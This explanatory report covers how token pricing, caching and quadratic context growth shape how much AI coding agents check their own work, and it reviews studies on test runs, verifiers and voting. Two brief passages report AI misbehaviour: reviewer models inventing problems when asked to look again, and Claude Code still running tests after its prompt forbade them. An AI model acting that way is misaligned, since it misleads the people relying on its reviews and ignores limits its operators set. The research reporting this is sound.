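# How inference cost limits the amount of self-verification AI agents do

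## What self-verification is and what it costs

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It can search and edit files, run programs and read the results, and it continues until it judges the work finished. A single task may take hundreds of model calls. Self-verification means any step an agent takes to find its own mistakes before it delivers its work, such as rereading a file before changing it, running a test suite, or asking a second model to critique a draft.

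Every such step takes time and uses tokens, the units of text, about four characters long, that models read and write and that providers charge for. Whoever runs an agent therefore chooses how much checking to pay for, or accepts the software's default settings. Most of the measurements come from coding agents, because a program's tests show fairly clearly whether the work is right.

### The agent loop and the forms of checking

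Suppose an invoicing program gets due dates wrong in leap years, and a developer asks an agent to fix it. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the developer's request. The model outputs a tool call to search the code. The harness runs the search, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The model then calls a tool to open the file with the date function, and another to change two lines in it. Its final response is a short message to the developer with no tool call, which ends the loop.

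*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's coding agent Codex in much the same way. It adds that each request to the model is independent, so the harness resends the entire conversation with every call. Most of the costs depend on this detail.

In this run the agent checked nothing. It had several ways to do so:

- It could re-read the file just before the edit, in case its picture of the code was out of date. That takes one more call and puts a second copy of the text into the conversation.
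- It could run the tests that the project already has. The command is a few words long, but the log that comes back may fill many pages.
- It could write a new test, here one for February 29, and run it. The model then has to generate code, and generated text is the expensive kind.
- It could review the finished draft against the request. This brings in little new text and consists mostly of thinking.
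- The harness could pass the change to an evaluator agent, a separate agent whose only job is to test and criticise. The evaluator starts its own conversation and has to read the code before it can judge it.
- The agent could produce several different fixes and select one, by running tests on each or by asking a model to choose. This multiplies the cost of the whole task and adds the cost of choosing.

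### How providers bill a check

Providers charge a lower rate for input, the text a model reads, than for output, the text it writes. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* explains that the rates differ because the chips process a request in two phases. The model first reads the whole prompt, then generates its answer one token at a time.

Claude Opus 5.5 is a suitable example because Anthropic, in *Claude Fable 5.2*, recommends it over the more expensive Fable for most everyday coding. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, listed the same rates on November 9. Tool results count as input, so the agent pays the input rate for a test log. Reasoning tokens, the text a model writes to itself before it acts, count as output,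 so a review that the model does in its reasoning tokens is billed at the higher output rate.

Caching makes it cheaper to send a model the same text repeatedly. The provider stores its processed form of a prompt and reuses it when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. On Opus 5.5, storing text for five minutes costs $5 per million tokens, a quarter more than ordinary input, and reading it back costs $0.20 per million, a twentieth of the ordinary rate.

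Prompt caching requires an exact match from the first token onward. Bolin lists changes that break the match in Codex, including switching models or changing the set of tools mid-conversation. For the same reason, an evaluator agent whose prompt begins with its own instructions starts with nothing in the cache.

### Why input grows with the square of the number of steps

Let the starting prompt be *P* tokens long, and let each step add *d* tokens, counting both what the model writes and what the tool returns. At call number *k* the model reads *P* + (*k* − 1)*d* tokens. Over *n* calls the total input is

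*nP* + *d* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

The second term contains *n*², so it outweighs the first in a long run. With a 10,000-token prompt and 2,000 tokens per step, 20 calls use a total of 580,000 input tokens and 40 calls use 1,960,000. Doubling the number of calls therefore multiplies the input tokens by 3.4.

By the same arithmetic, a single check whose log of *L* tokens arrives at call *j* adds *L*(*n* − *j*) tokens to the total, because the log is part of the prompt at every later call. Zivtech's *The Economics of Claude Code*, a practitioner's account, puts the output of a 100-test run at 15,000 to 30,000 tokens and describes one such result that was billed thirty-two more times.

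Much of the text that agents carry along in this way is no longer useful. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) divides this waste into useless, redundant and expired text. A test log, for example, expires once the agent edits the code that was tested. *TraceLite* (2026) reports that 41.75% of tool outputs share lines with another output in the same run. In one run on a bug in the web framework Django, the test command failed with a configuration error, and its output repeated a list of changes the agent had seen one step earlier.

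Caching shrinks the part of the customer's bill that grows quadratically, but doesn't remove it as long as cache reads cost anything. On Opus 5.5, that part falls to a twentieth of its former size. Bolin writes that with cache hits the work of running the model grows linearly instead of quadratically, while *FlowPlan* (2026) objects that caching lowers the price but leaves the number of tokens processed unchanged. They differ because Bolin counts fresh computation and *FlowPlan* counts the length of the prompts.

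### Three test runs at current prices

Suppose an agent completes a task in 20 calls to Opus 5.5, with the sizes above: a 10,000-token starting prompt, then 500 tokens of output and 1,500 tokens of tool results per call. These sizes are invented and fairly modest. The checked version adds three calls, the 10th, 16th and 22nd of 23, and each returns a 20,000-token test log.

Without tests, the model reads 580,000 tokens for $2.32 and writes 10,000 for $0.20. With caching, the provider stores 48,000 of the input tokens once for $0.24 and reads back the other 532,000 for $0.11, and the output costs the same. The three test runs raise total input to 1,124,500 tokens, of which 109,500 are new text.

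| Task on Opus 5.5 | Without caching | With caching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 calls, no tests | $2.52 | $0.55 |
| 23 calls, three full test logs | $4.73 | $0.98 |
| 23 calls, three logs cut to 1,500 tokens | $3.17 | $0.64 |

Testing three times adds $2.21 without caching and $0.43 with it, which nearly doubles the bill in both cases, but for different reasons. Without caching, the first log costs $1.04 because the model reads it thirteen times at full price. With caching, it costs 10 cents to store and 5 cents for the twelve later readings. On this model, text has to be re-read 25 times before the re-reading costs as much as the storage. In a run of this size, a check is expensive because of the log's length when it first arrives, and a harness that passes on only the failures cuts the price of a test run from about 14 cents to 3.

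Caching can also fail for checks in particular, because a slow check can outlast the cache. If the second test run takes six minutes, the five-minute cache expires, and the provider has to store the preceding 58,500 tokens again. That adds 28 cents, about twice the price of an ordinary test run in this example. The six minutes of machine time cost less than a cent, since Anthropic charges $0.08 per hour of running time for the agents it hosts. A customer can pay for a one-hour cache instead, at $8 per million tokens stored.

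Deleting an old log isn't a simple solution either. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) explains that changing an early turn breaks the match from that point on, so the provider bills every later turn as new input at the next call. If the harness in the example removed the first log just before call 16, it would pay almost 4 cents to store the following turns again and save just over 3 cents over the rest of the run. Cutting the log before it enters the conversation avoids this.

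Real tasks are often much larger than this one. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real project, Franzen reports an average cost of $6.72 per task for Fable 5.2 at "High" reasoning effort.

### What agents consume in practice

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, April 2026) contains the most detailed measurements of agents' consumption. The researchers ran eight models in OpenHands, an open-source harness, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports with hidden tests for the fixes. Each model attempted each task four times, for a total of 16,000 runs. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all since overtaken.

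Agentic coding consumed over a thousand times as many tokens as a chat about code or a single-answer programming puzzle. Most of the difference was input. (The paper calls the growth of input exponential, but it is quadratic when steps are of similar size, as explained above.) In a closer analysis of Sonnet 4.5, cache reads were the largest item in every phase, in both tokens and dollars. The cost of re-reading rose slowly and steadily through a run, while total cost spiked when new text entered the context. In one 31-round bug fix that the paper traces, the agent ran tests in two of the rounds where fresh input dominated the cost.

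Cache reads probably make up a smaller share of the cost today, because their price has fallen from a tenth of the input rate on Sonnet 4.5 to a twentieth on Opus 5.5. *Two Meters* (paddo, 2026) priced ten days of the developer's own logs and found that cache reads made up 67% of the cost on Claude Fable 5 and output 12%. Anthropic then cut the cache-read price by three quarters with Fable 5.1, and output rose to about a quarter of the cost. These figures come from one person's workload, and part of the shift came from the newer model writing more. But as re-reading gets cheaper, the thinking and test-writing that checking requires take up more of the bill.

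Consumption also varied a great deal between attempts at the same task. Bai and colleagues found gaps of up to 30-fold, though the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

Spending more on inference did not reliably improve results. Tasks that consumed more tokens had lower success rates, but hard tasks both take longer and fail more often, so Bai and colleagues also compared the four runs of the same model on the same task. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files.

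This second comparison holds difficulty fixed, but it is still a correlation, because nobody in the study told agents to check more or less. An agent that misreads the bug at the start will search aimlessly, cost more and fail, and in that case the early mistake causes both the high cost and the failure. The count of repeated file views also doesn't separate careful second looks before an edit from aimless returns to the same file. The results are therefore good evidence that a high cost doesn't indicate careful work, but weak evidence about what one more test run would have done.

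The agents were poor at predicting their own token use. Bai and colleagues let each model inspect the code and then estimate how many tokens the fix would take. The correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39 at best, and all eight models guessed too low, especially for input tokens. Sonnet 4.5's estimate cost about a third as much as the task itself, and two older Claude models' estimates cost more than twice as much as the task. An agent that underestimates the work ahead is poorly placed to budget for checks at the end.

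### How much of the spending goes to checking

Bai and colleagues classified 16.6% of all Sonnet 4.5 rounds as validation, meaning tests and regression checks. This is a share of rounds, not of money, and it excludes some checking that they put in other categories, such as reproducing the bug at the start and the final checks before the summary.

A far higher figure, 59.4% of tokens for code review, comes from Salim and Khatoonabadi (2026), in *Tokenomics*. They recorded 30 runs of ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company by having agents in roles such as programmer and tester talk to one another. All the agents ran on GPT-5, and the tasks were small programs written from scratch, from a Fibonacci generator to a chess game. Writing the first version took only 8.6% of tokens on average, and testing took 10.3% in the 12 runs in which it happened at all. (The averages for the stages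 add up to more than 100% because some cover only the runs that included the stage.)

The setting is narrow, and the paper is presented as work in progress. In ChatDev's review stage, the programmer agent also rewrites the code during the dialogue, so the 59.4% includes much repair. The two agents also pass the full code back and forth, which inflates input. When the program is new, the first coding stage has almost nothing to read, whereas an agent fixing a bug in a large project spends much of its effort navigating the existing code.

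Other systems divide their tokens differently. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), editing used the largest share of tokens on software development tasks for two single-agent systems, at 45.2% for OpenHands and 48.9% for Trae. In a third, SWE-Agent, the largest share was 51.2% for execution, a category that presumably includes test runs along with every other command. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that review used about 85% of tokens across 465 code changes written by agents. That total excludes the tokens used to write the changes, because the pipeline only reviewed and repaired finished ones. Review also ran on every change, while repair ran only when the reviewers had left comments. These shares depend heavily on how each system was designed, so a figure from one is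 a poor guide to token use in another.

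## When another check is worth its cost

In the 20-call task priced above, a full test run added about 14 cents. Whether the run is worth it depends on how likely the work is to be wrong, how often the tests would catch an error, and how much that error would cost if it were delivered.

### The decision rule

Let

- *p* be the probability that the work contains an error,
- *d* the detection rate, which is the probability that the check flags an error that is really there,
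- *r* the probability that the agent then repairs it,
- *L* the loss if the error reaches the customer,
- *f* the false-alarm rate, which is the probability that the check flags correct work,
- *h* the loss from a false alarm, such as time spent hunting for a bug that doesn't exist,
- *c* the cost of running the check.

The check pays if

*p* · *d* · *r* · *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *h*.

The left side is a product because a check saves nothing unless an error exists, the check flags it and the agent fixes it. On the right, the customer pays *c* for every check and *h* only when the check flags correct work. The rule leaves out the price of the repair, which one can subtract from *L*. It also counts an error as a full loss if the agent finds it but can't fix it, although a warning to the user would be worth something. *L* is the loss to whoever decides whether to run the check, so it excludes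 losses to third parties.

Suppose the leap-year fix has a 30% chance of being wrong, and delivering a wrong fix would cost $50 in developer time. The agent repairs 70% of the errors it finds, and 5% of correct fixes trigger a false alarm that costs $10.

| | Weak check (*d* = 0.2) | Strong check (*d* = 0.6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected saving | $2.10 | $6.30 |
| Expected cost of false alarms | $0.35 | $0.35 |
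| Most the check is worth | $1.75 | $5.95 |
| Probability of an error after a pass | 27% | 15% |

A 14-cent test run is well worth its cost in both columns. If it is a strong check, it remains worth running until the probability of an error falls below 3%, or until the loss from an error falls below about $4. Token prices are therefore rarely the reason a single test run isn't worth its cost on professional work. In this example, false alarms cost more than twice as much as the tokens.

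In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured most of these quantities for ten command-line agents on the benchmark TerminalBench 2.1. They located the point at which each agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt the machine in that state and ran the benchmark's official tests on it to see whether the agent's own checks were correct.

The agents checked their work in 99.53% of cases. They detected 61.43% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49.36% of the errors they detected. They passed 90.25% of the correct solutions, so *f* was at most about 0.1. With these rates in place of the invented ones, and *p*, *L* and *h* unchanged, the check is worth up to $3.87 instead of $5.95. Most of the difference comes from failed repairs. Repair rates also varied more between models (24% to 76%) than detection rates did (49% to 72%).

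### What a passed check tells

When a check finds nothing, the probability of an error falls to

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

In the last row of the table, a pass from the weak check lowers the risk only from 30% to 27%, which gives the agent little reason to deliver its work with more confidence.

In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, only 51.52% of the solutions that passed an agent's own check were correct, even though the detection rate was 61%. Together, the rates imply that roughly seven in ten first solutions were wrong. When so many first solutions are wrong, passing one check is weak evidence that a solution is correct, and we should expect some failed fixes to pass the agent's own tests.

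The same formula gives the value of checking again. If each strong check has a 60% chance of catching any remaining error, the first is worth $5.95, the second $2.79, the third $1.02 and the fourth 17 cents. The fifth would lose money even if it were free to run, because almost everything it flagged would be a false alarm.

### Why a second check by the same model is worth less

Those figures assume that the checks are independent, meaning that errors the first check missed are no harder for the second to catch. That is implausible when the same model runs both. Suppose half of all errors are obvious and the model catches 90% of them, while the other half are subtle and it catches 30%. It still catches 60% of errors overall, but seven in eight of those the first check misses are subtle. The second check therefore catches only 37.5% of the remaining errors and is worth $1.58 instead of $2.79.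 If the model caught every obvious error the first time and never caught the subtle ones, a second check would add only false alarms.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, because the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4. A cheaper outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude. The exact percentages deserve some caution because Song excluded one baseline run whose records might not be unedited model output.

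Repetition can raise the false-alarm rate as well. In an earlier preprint by Song, *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), a second round of review raised the number of real errors found per document from 2.64 to 3.03, and the number of false findings from 5.23 to 8.47. The first round produced about two false findings for each real error, while the second added about eight for each additional real error. Song attributes this to the pressure on a reviewer to report something when told to look again, which leads it to invent problems once the easy ones are gone.

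Using several different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their errors. If the average correlation between the errors of two judges is φ, then *n* judges carry as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)φ)

independent ones. The measured φ was 0.39, so two judges are worth 1.44 independent votes and nine are worth 2.2. No number of such judges would be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

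Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct and deliberately included contested sentences, so nine models may "err" together on a sentence that people also dispute. Bugs in a program are usually less ambiguous. But shared errors also appear in other studies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among models from the same developer and among more accurate models, which suggests that better models may not solve the problem.

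In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models of up to 72 billion parameters as verifiers of their own and one another's answers. They measured the gain from a verifier as the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of all answers. Models gained least from verifying their own answers and most from a verifier in another model family, and verifiers were more likely to accept wrong answers that resembled their own. Verification helped more on mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

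Newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from a separate review of their own answers, probably because they had already checked their work once or twice while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of outputs from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

*Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that most of these built-in rechecks only confirm an earlier step, and concluded that models check too much. But a low rate of finding errors isn't enough to show that. With the values above, a 14-cent check that finds an error once in fifty runs still just about covers its cost.

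A check that works differently from the earlier ones seems to help. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that their system found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. Human readers and twelve rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed it. This is a single case, but if the rounds had been independent and each had even a 20% chance of catching the mistake, all twelve would have missed it only 7% of the time.

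### Splitting a budget between answers and checks

An agent can also spend the price of a check on another attempt at the task. Researchers have studied this choice mostly on mathematics problems, where two methods compete:

- In *majority voting*, also called self-consistency, the model solves the problem many times and the harness takes the most common final answer.
- In *model-based verification*, a model reads each candidate solution, reasons through it and gives a verdict. The harness may collect several verdicts per candidate and picks the candidate with the best average.

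Voting requires no inference beyond generating the solutions, but it fails whenever the most common answer is wrong. A good verifier can pick out a correct answer even when only one attempt in fifty reached it.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two at equal cost. Earlier work had compared them at an equal number of solutions, which made verification look four times as efficient because it ignored the cost of the verdicts. If *S* is the number of solutions, *V* the number of verdicts on each, and λ the length of a verdict relative to a solution, the total cost in units of one solution is

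*C* = *S*(1 + λ*V*).

The trained verifiers wrote about twice as much as the solvers, so each verdict cost about twice as much as a solution (λ = 2). Generating eight solutions and checking each one 32 times therefore cost as much as generating 520 solutions and voting among them.

The multiples below are relative to the compute at which voting reached its best result. In every row, the same model solved the problems and verified the solutions. In the first three rows, the model received extra training for its role as verifier.

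| Model and benchmark | Compute to match voting | Compute for a further gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8× | 128× for 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× for nearly double the success rate |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64× | 512× for 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4× | 64× for 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, GPQA | – | 256× for 2.5% |
| QwQ 32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× for 2.5% |

MATH and AIME are sets of competition math problems, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions. With a small compute budget, voting did better than verification in every test. Verification overtook it only after voting had stopped improving, which happened at around 128 solutions for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH. Verification helped most on hard problems, where the right answer is seldom the most common one.

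Once verification is worthwhile, the best number of solutions and the best number of verdicts per solution both grow as powers of the budget *C*, with solutions growing faster in all three models. For Llama 3.1 8B, solutions grew as *C*^0.57 and verdicts per solution as *C*^0.39, so a budget ten times larger calls for 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many verdicts on each. The exponents were 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen2.5 7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for Llama 3.3 70B.

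These are small or old models, so the multiples probably don't carry over to current ones. They could now be higher or lower. Training a verifier cut the compute it needed by a factor of up to 16, which suggests that verification becomes more competitive as models get better at it. But Lu and colleagues' results suggest that a strong reasoning model has less to gain from judging itself.

These comparisons also apply only partly to agents. Voting requires answers that can be matched, such as numbers or option letters. Two correct bug fixes may have almost no lines in common, so a coding agent can't simply count which fix is most common. But it can often run tests, which are cheaper and more independent than asking the same model again.

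### Newer curves from mathematics and science

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski et al., 2026) repeated the comparison with a more elaborate verifier. The system rewrites a solution as a chain of small steps, has models judge every step, and either certifies the answer or declines to give one. It ran on small open models, mostly with 14 to 32 billion parameters. On GPQA, certified answers were right 87.6% of the time, compared with 56.3% for all first answers, but the system certified only 35% of attempts.

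The verifier wrote about 44,800 tokens per problem, while one solution took 5,300. For the same number of output tokens, the solver could answer each problem eight times, and the researchers could keep only the answers on which enough attempts agreed. Like the verifier, this method selected 35% of problems, and 82.9% of the selected answers were right. The 4.8-point difference in accuracy between the two methods has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the experiment doesn't show which is better.

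On a sample of MATH-500, where the models already got 93–97% right, certification raised accuracy by at most 5 points and reduced coverage by 13 to 27 points. The decision rule predicts this result when *p* is small. Much of the money also went to solutions that never reached a judge. In one diagnostic run, 52 of 88 completed problems failed while the system was still rewriting the solution.

The most recent accuracy-versus-spending curves show a clearer benefit from verification, provided the extra money buys a different kind of check. Nie and colleagues study proofs that a human expert must eventually read. Because valid proofs are rare in such a search, the researchers let a verifier reject at most 5% of them and measure how many invalid proofs it can filter out. They deliberately chose weaker models, mainly gpt-oss-120b, because the latest models might solve the test problems outright.

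Having the same model vote more times on whether a proof was valid soon stopped helping. On Putnam100, a set of competition proofs, 16 votes filtered out 41.4% of invalid proofs and 64 votes filtered out 39.7%. The researchers' own system, OSVerify, divides a proof into parts, looks for possible errors in each, and separately asks whether each suspected error is real and serious. At about 128,000 tokens per proof, it filtered out 86.2% of invalid proofs, compared with 41.4% for voting. Training the model that judges the suspected errors raised OSVerify's result to 94.8% at the same budget.

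That gap may overstate the system's advantage. All valid proofs in Putnam100 were official human solutions and all invalid ones came from AI models, so a verifier could do better by recognising the style. On FirstProof-Eval, a set of research-level problems with solutions by people and several AI systems, the gap was smaller: 35.9% for voting, 58.0% for OSVerify and 62.3% with the trained judge. The researchers also chose each rejection threshold using the test data. When they used separate valid proofs instead, OSVerify still filtered out 77.6% on Putnam100, while voting filtered out none.

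On a third benchmark, the full procedure used about 187,000 tokens per proof. At Opus 5.5 prices, they would cost roughly $2.40, which is more than the weak check in the example above is worth but less than the strong check is worth.

These experiments also help with a disagreement about how to combine verdicts. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) found majority voting over verdicts nearly useless for proofs, and recommended rejecting a proof if any single verdict finds an error. Under the tight limits of Nie and colleagues, that approach was mostly unusable because it rejected too many valid proofs. Both results make sense under the decision rule. Using five independent weak checks instead of one, and letting any of them reject, raises *d* from 0.2 to 0.67 but also raises *f* from 0.05 to 0.23. With *h* at $10, the five checks are worth up to $5.48, three times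 as much as one. If rejecting a valid proof costs $50, the five checks lose money, while a single check still gains slightly.

### Why a fixed number of checks wastes money

Most harnesses have no way to measure *p* for a particular task in advance. The simplest policy is to give every task the same number of attempts and checks, but that means too many for easy tasks and too few for hard ones. Suppose a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and a reliable test recognises a correct solution. Two attempts give a 99% chance of solving the easy problem, while the hard one takes 29 attempts to reach 95%. If both get 15 attempts, the agent wastes 13 on the easy problem and still fails on the hard one about a fifth of the time.

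Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, work out the best alternative for a system in which a model generates candidates, a cheap scoring model ranks them, and an expensive verifier has the final say. Let *g* be the price of generating and scoring one candidate, *v* the price of verifying one, and *q* a candidate's chance of passing, given its score. If one knew these chances, the cheapest policy would be to verify a candidate exactly when *q* exceeds a threshold τ, where τ solves

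*v* · E[max(*q* − τ, 0)] = τ · *g*,

and E stands for the average over candidates. The expected cost of finding a correct solution is then *v*/τ.

For example, suppose generating a candidate costs *g* = 1 and verifying it costs *v* = 10. One candidate in ten looks promising and passes half the time, and the rest pass 2% of the time. The threshold is then 0.25 and the expected cost is 40, whereas verifying every candidate would cost 162. The threshold follows the same logic as the decision rule. Success saves the 40 units that further search would cost, so a 25% chance of success is worth 10 units, the cost of one verification.

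In practice, these chances are unknown. The paper's algorithm therefore starts with a small batch, verifies the top-ranked candidates and, if none passes, roughly doubles its spending and tries again, so it stops early on easy problems. In tests, it solved all 27 competition mathematics problems and all 83 programming problems. The cheapest fixed policy that also solved them all cost 2.9 times as much in mathematics and 5.5 times as much in programming. When limited to the algorithm's average budget, the best fixed policy succeeded in 74.4% of mathematics trials and 88.0% of programming trials.

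The generators were small, with 7 and 3 billion parameters. The researchers kept only problems for which at least one sampled solution was correct, which removed 33 of the 60 mathematics problems. On a problem the model can't solve, the algorithm would keep doubling its compute forever, so a real agent also needs a rule for giving up.

Difficulty also varies within a single problem. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, Qu (2026) let a system verify individual steps of a solution and choose how many candidate steps to check at each point. Qu tested the system on the MATH-500 benchmark using the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, a very small model by current standards.

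| Method | Verifier calls per problem | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One answer | none | 30.6% |
| Best-scored of 64 answers | 64 | 42.4% |
| Majority vote over 64 answers | none | 44.6% |
| Beam search, which keeps the four best partial solutions | 64 | 51.8% |
| Adaptive checking of steps | 44.8 | 55.2% |

The adaptive system beat beam search by 3.4 points with 30% fewer verifier calls. Only part of the gain came from adapting the number of checks. A version that verified every candidate step made 64 calls and scored 45.0%. Discarding steps with formal errors, such as undefined symbols, cut the calls to 58 and raised the score to 47.6%. Ranking the remaining steps before verification then cut the calls to 54 and raised the score to 51.8%. Varying the number of checks added the last 3.4 points and accounted for almost half of the saved calls.

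Outside mathematics, *BudgetVerify* (2026) applies the idea to questions about financial data. For each answer, a learned rule chooses between no check, a light check with revision, and a heavy check that solves the problem again from scratch before judging the answer. Across six commercial and open models, the rule performed better than giving every answer the light check. It often performed nearly as well as giving every answer the heavy check, while using fewer tokens. When an answer was already correct, no check was often the best choice.

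## How much testing coding agents do, and what happens when it is restricted

Most coding agents have no such rule and decide at each step whether to run a test. How often they run tests varies widely with the model and the harness. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted the test runs in 7,745 public traces, the full logs that accompany agents' scores on the SWE-bench leaderboard. The traces cover SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of 300 bugs.

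Agents ran tests 8.8 times per task on average. That figure gives equal weight to each of 19 combinations of agent, model and benchmark, and the average per trace works out at 9.8. These are some of the combinations on the Verified set:

| Harness | Model | Test runs per task | Share of runs in the last third of the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4 | 3.3 | 29% |
| OpenHands | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.7 | 44% |
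| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.7 | 54% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 4.1 | 50% |
| LiveSWEAgent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9 | 36% |
| Mini-SWE-agent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.5 | 49% |
| Mini-SWE-agent | GPT-5.2 | 2.0 | 76% |

How much an agent tests depends on both the model and the harness. In OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4 tested more than four times as often as GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5 ran one and a half times as many tests in LiveSWEAgent as in Mini-SWE-agent, a much simpler harness. Newer models mostly test more than older ones, but OpenAI's recent models are an exception.

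### Five levels of access to testing

To find out what the test runs contribute, Lin and colleagues gave the same bugs to the same agents with different amounts of testing allowed. They used Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" reasoning effort, and the open-source agent OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder, a much weaker model with 32 billion parameters. Each agent attempted the first 100 bugs of each benchmark once in each of five settings, which makes 3,000 attempts:

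- *Prohibited.* The prompt told the agent not to run tests, and the researchers did not install the libraries that the project depends on. The agent could still search, read and edit files.
- *Quota of one* and *quota of three.* The prompt gave the agent a budget of one or three test runs, with a script counting as 0.3 of a run. It also called unused budget a "wasted opportunity".
- *Budget-guided.* The agent could test as much as it liked, but the prompt asked it to keep the cost in mind.
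- *Unrestricted.* The prompt set no limits.

The main outcome was the resolve rate, the share of bugs whose fix passes the benchmark's hidden tests. Each row covers 100 bugs, so the percentages are also counts.

| Agent and benchmark | Prohibited | Quota of one | Quota of three | Budget-guided | Unrestricted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Lite | 63% | 61% | 62% | 63% | 64% |
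| Claude Code, Verified | 64% | 64% | 65% | 67% | 67% |
| Codex, Lite | 74% | 68% | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| Codex, Verified | 73% | 72% | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7% | 14% | 7% | 9% | 6% |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13% | 17% | 11% | 13% | 14% |

For the two commercial agents, prohibiting tests lowered the resolve rate by 1.25 points on average. Of the 600 pairs of attempts with and without tests, 547 ended the same way. In 29 pairs the agent succeeded only with tests, and in 24 it succeeded only without them.

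The costs differed much more. This table gives the total tokens per task, in thousands, and the time in minutes:

| Agent and benchmark | Prohibited | Quota of one | Quota of three | Budget-guided | Unrestricted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Lite | 69k, 9 min | 105k, 14 min | 139k, 15 min | 144k, 15 min | 158k, 17 min |
| Claude Code, Verified | 63k, 10 min | 125k, 15 min | 126k, 16 min | 134k, 17 min | 167k, 21 min |
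| Codex, Lite | 409k, 10 min | 375k, 10 min | 524k, 11 min | 499k, 10 min | 473k, 10 min |
| Codex, Verified | 539k, 12 min | 410k, 11 min | 579k, 11 min | 491k, 11 min | 544k, 12 min |
| OpenCode, Lite | 196k, 10 min | 364k, 15 min | 350k, 18 min | 446k, 18 min | 266k, 17 min |
| OpenCode, Verified | 109k, 7 min | 337k, 17 min | 351k, 18 min | 394k, 19 min | 337k, 21 min |

Without tests, Claude Code used 56% fewer tokens on Lite and 62% fewer on Verified, and took about half as long. Codex used 13.5% fewer tokens on Lite and 1% fewer on Verified. Testing accounted for little of Codex's token use, since it ran tests about a third as often as Claude Code when unrestricted and used six to nine times as many tokens as Claude Code even without tests. Prohibiting tests also saves the customer the work of setting up and maintaining a test environment for every project, which the table doesn't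 include.

The quota results are harder to interpret because the quotas were stated in the prompt but not enforced. With a quota of one test run per task, Codex launched about 1.2, while Claude Code launched more than six.

This matters most for OpenCode, which had its best results with the quota of one. Lin and colleagues suggest that too much test output crowds the small model's 65,000-token context window, and that capping tests prevents this. Without a limit, OpenCode produced any fix for only 50 of the Lite bugs and 56 of the Verified ones, compared with 74 and 76 under the quota. But their own counts don't fit this explanation well, because on Lite OpenCode launched more test runs per task with the quota (12.9) than without it (10.7), and used more tokens too. Something in the quota prompt seems to have helped, but it can't have been a reduction in testing.

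The prohibition also failed to stop all testing, though it was more effective. Claude Code still launched about 0.8 test runs per task, and about half of those returned a clear pass or fail. The researchers therefore repeated the Verified experiment with Claude Code's test commands blocked in the software. It fixed 63 bugs instead of 67, a gap of 4 points.

### Tests that agents write themselves

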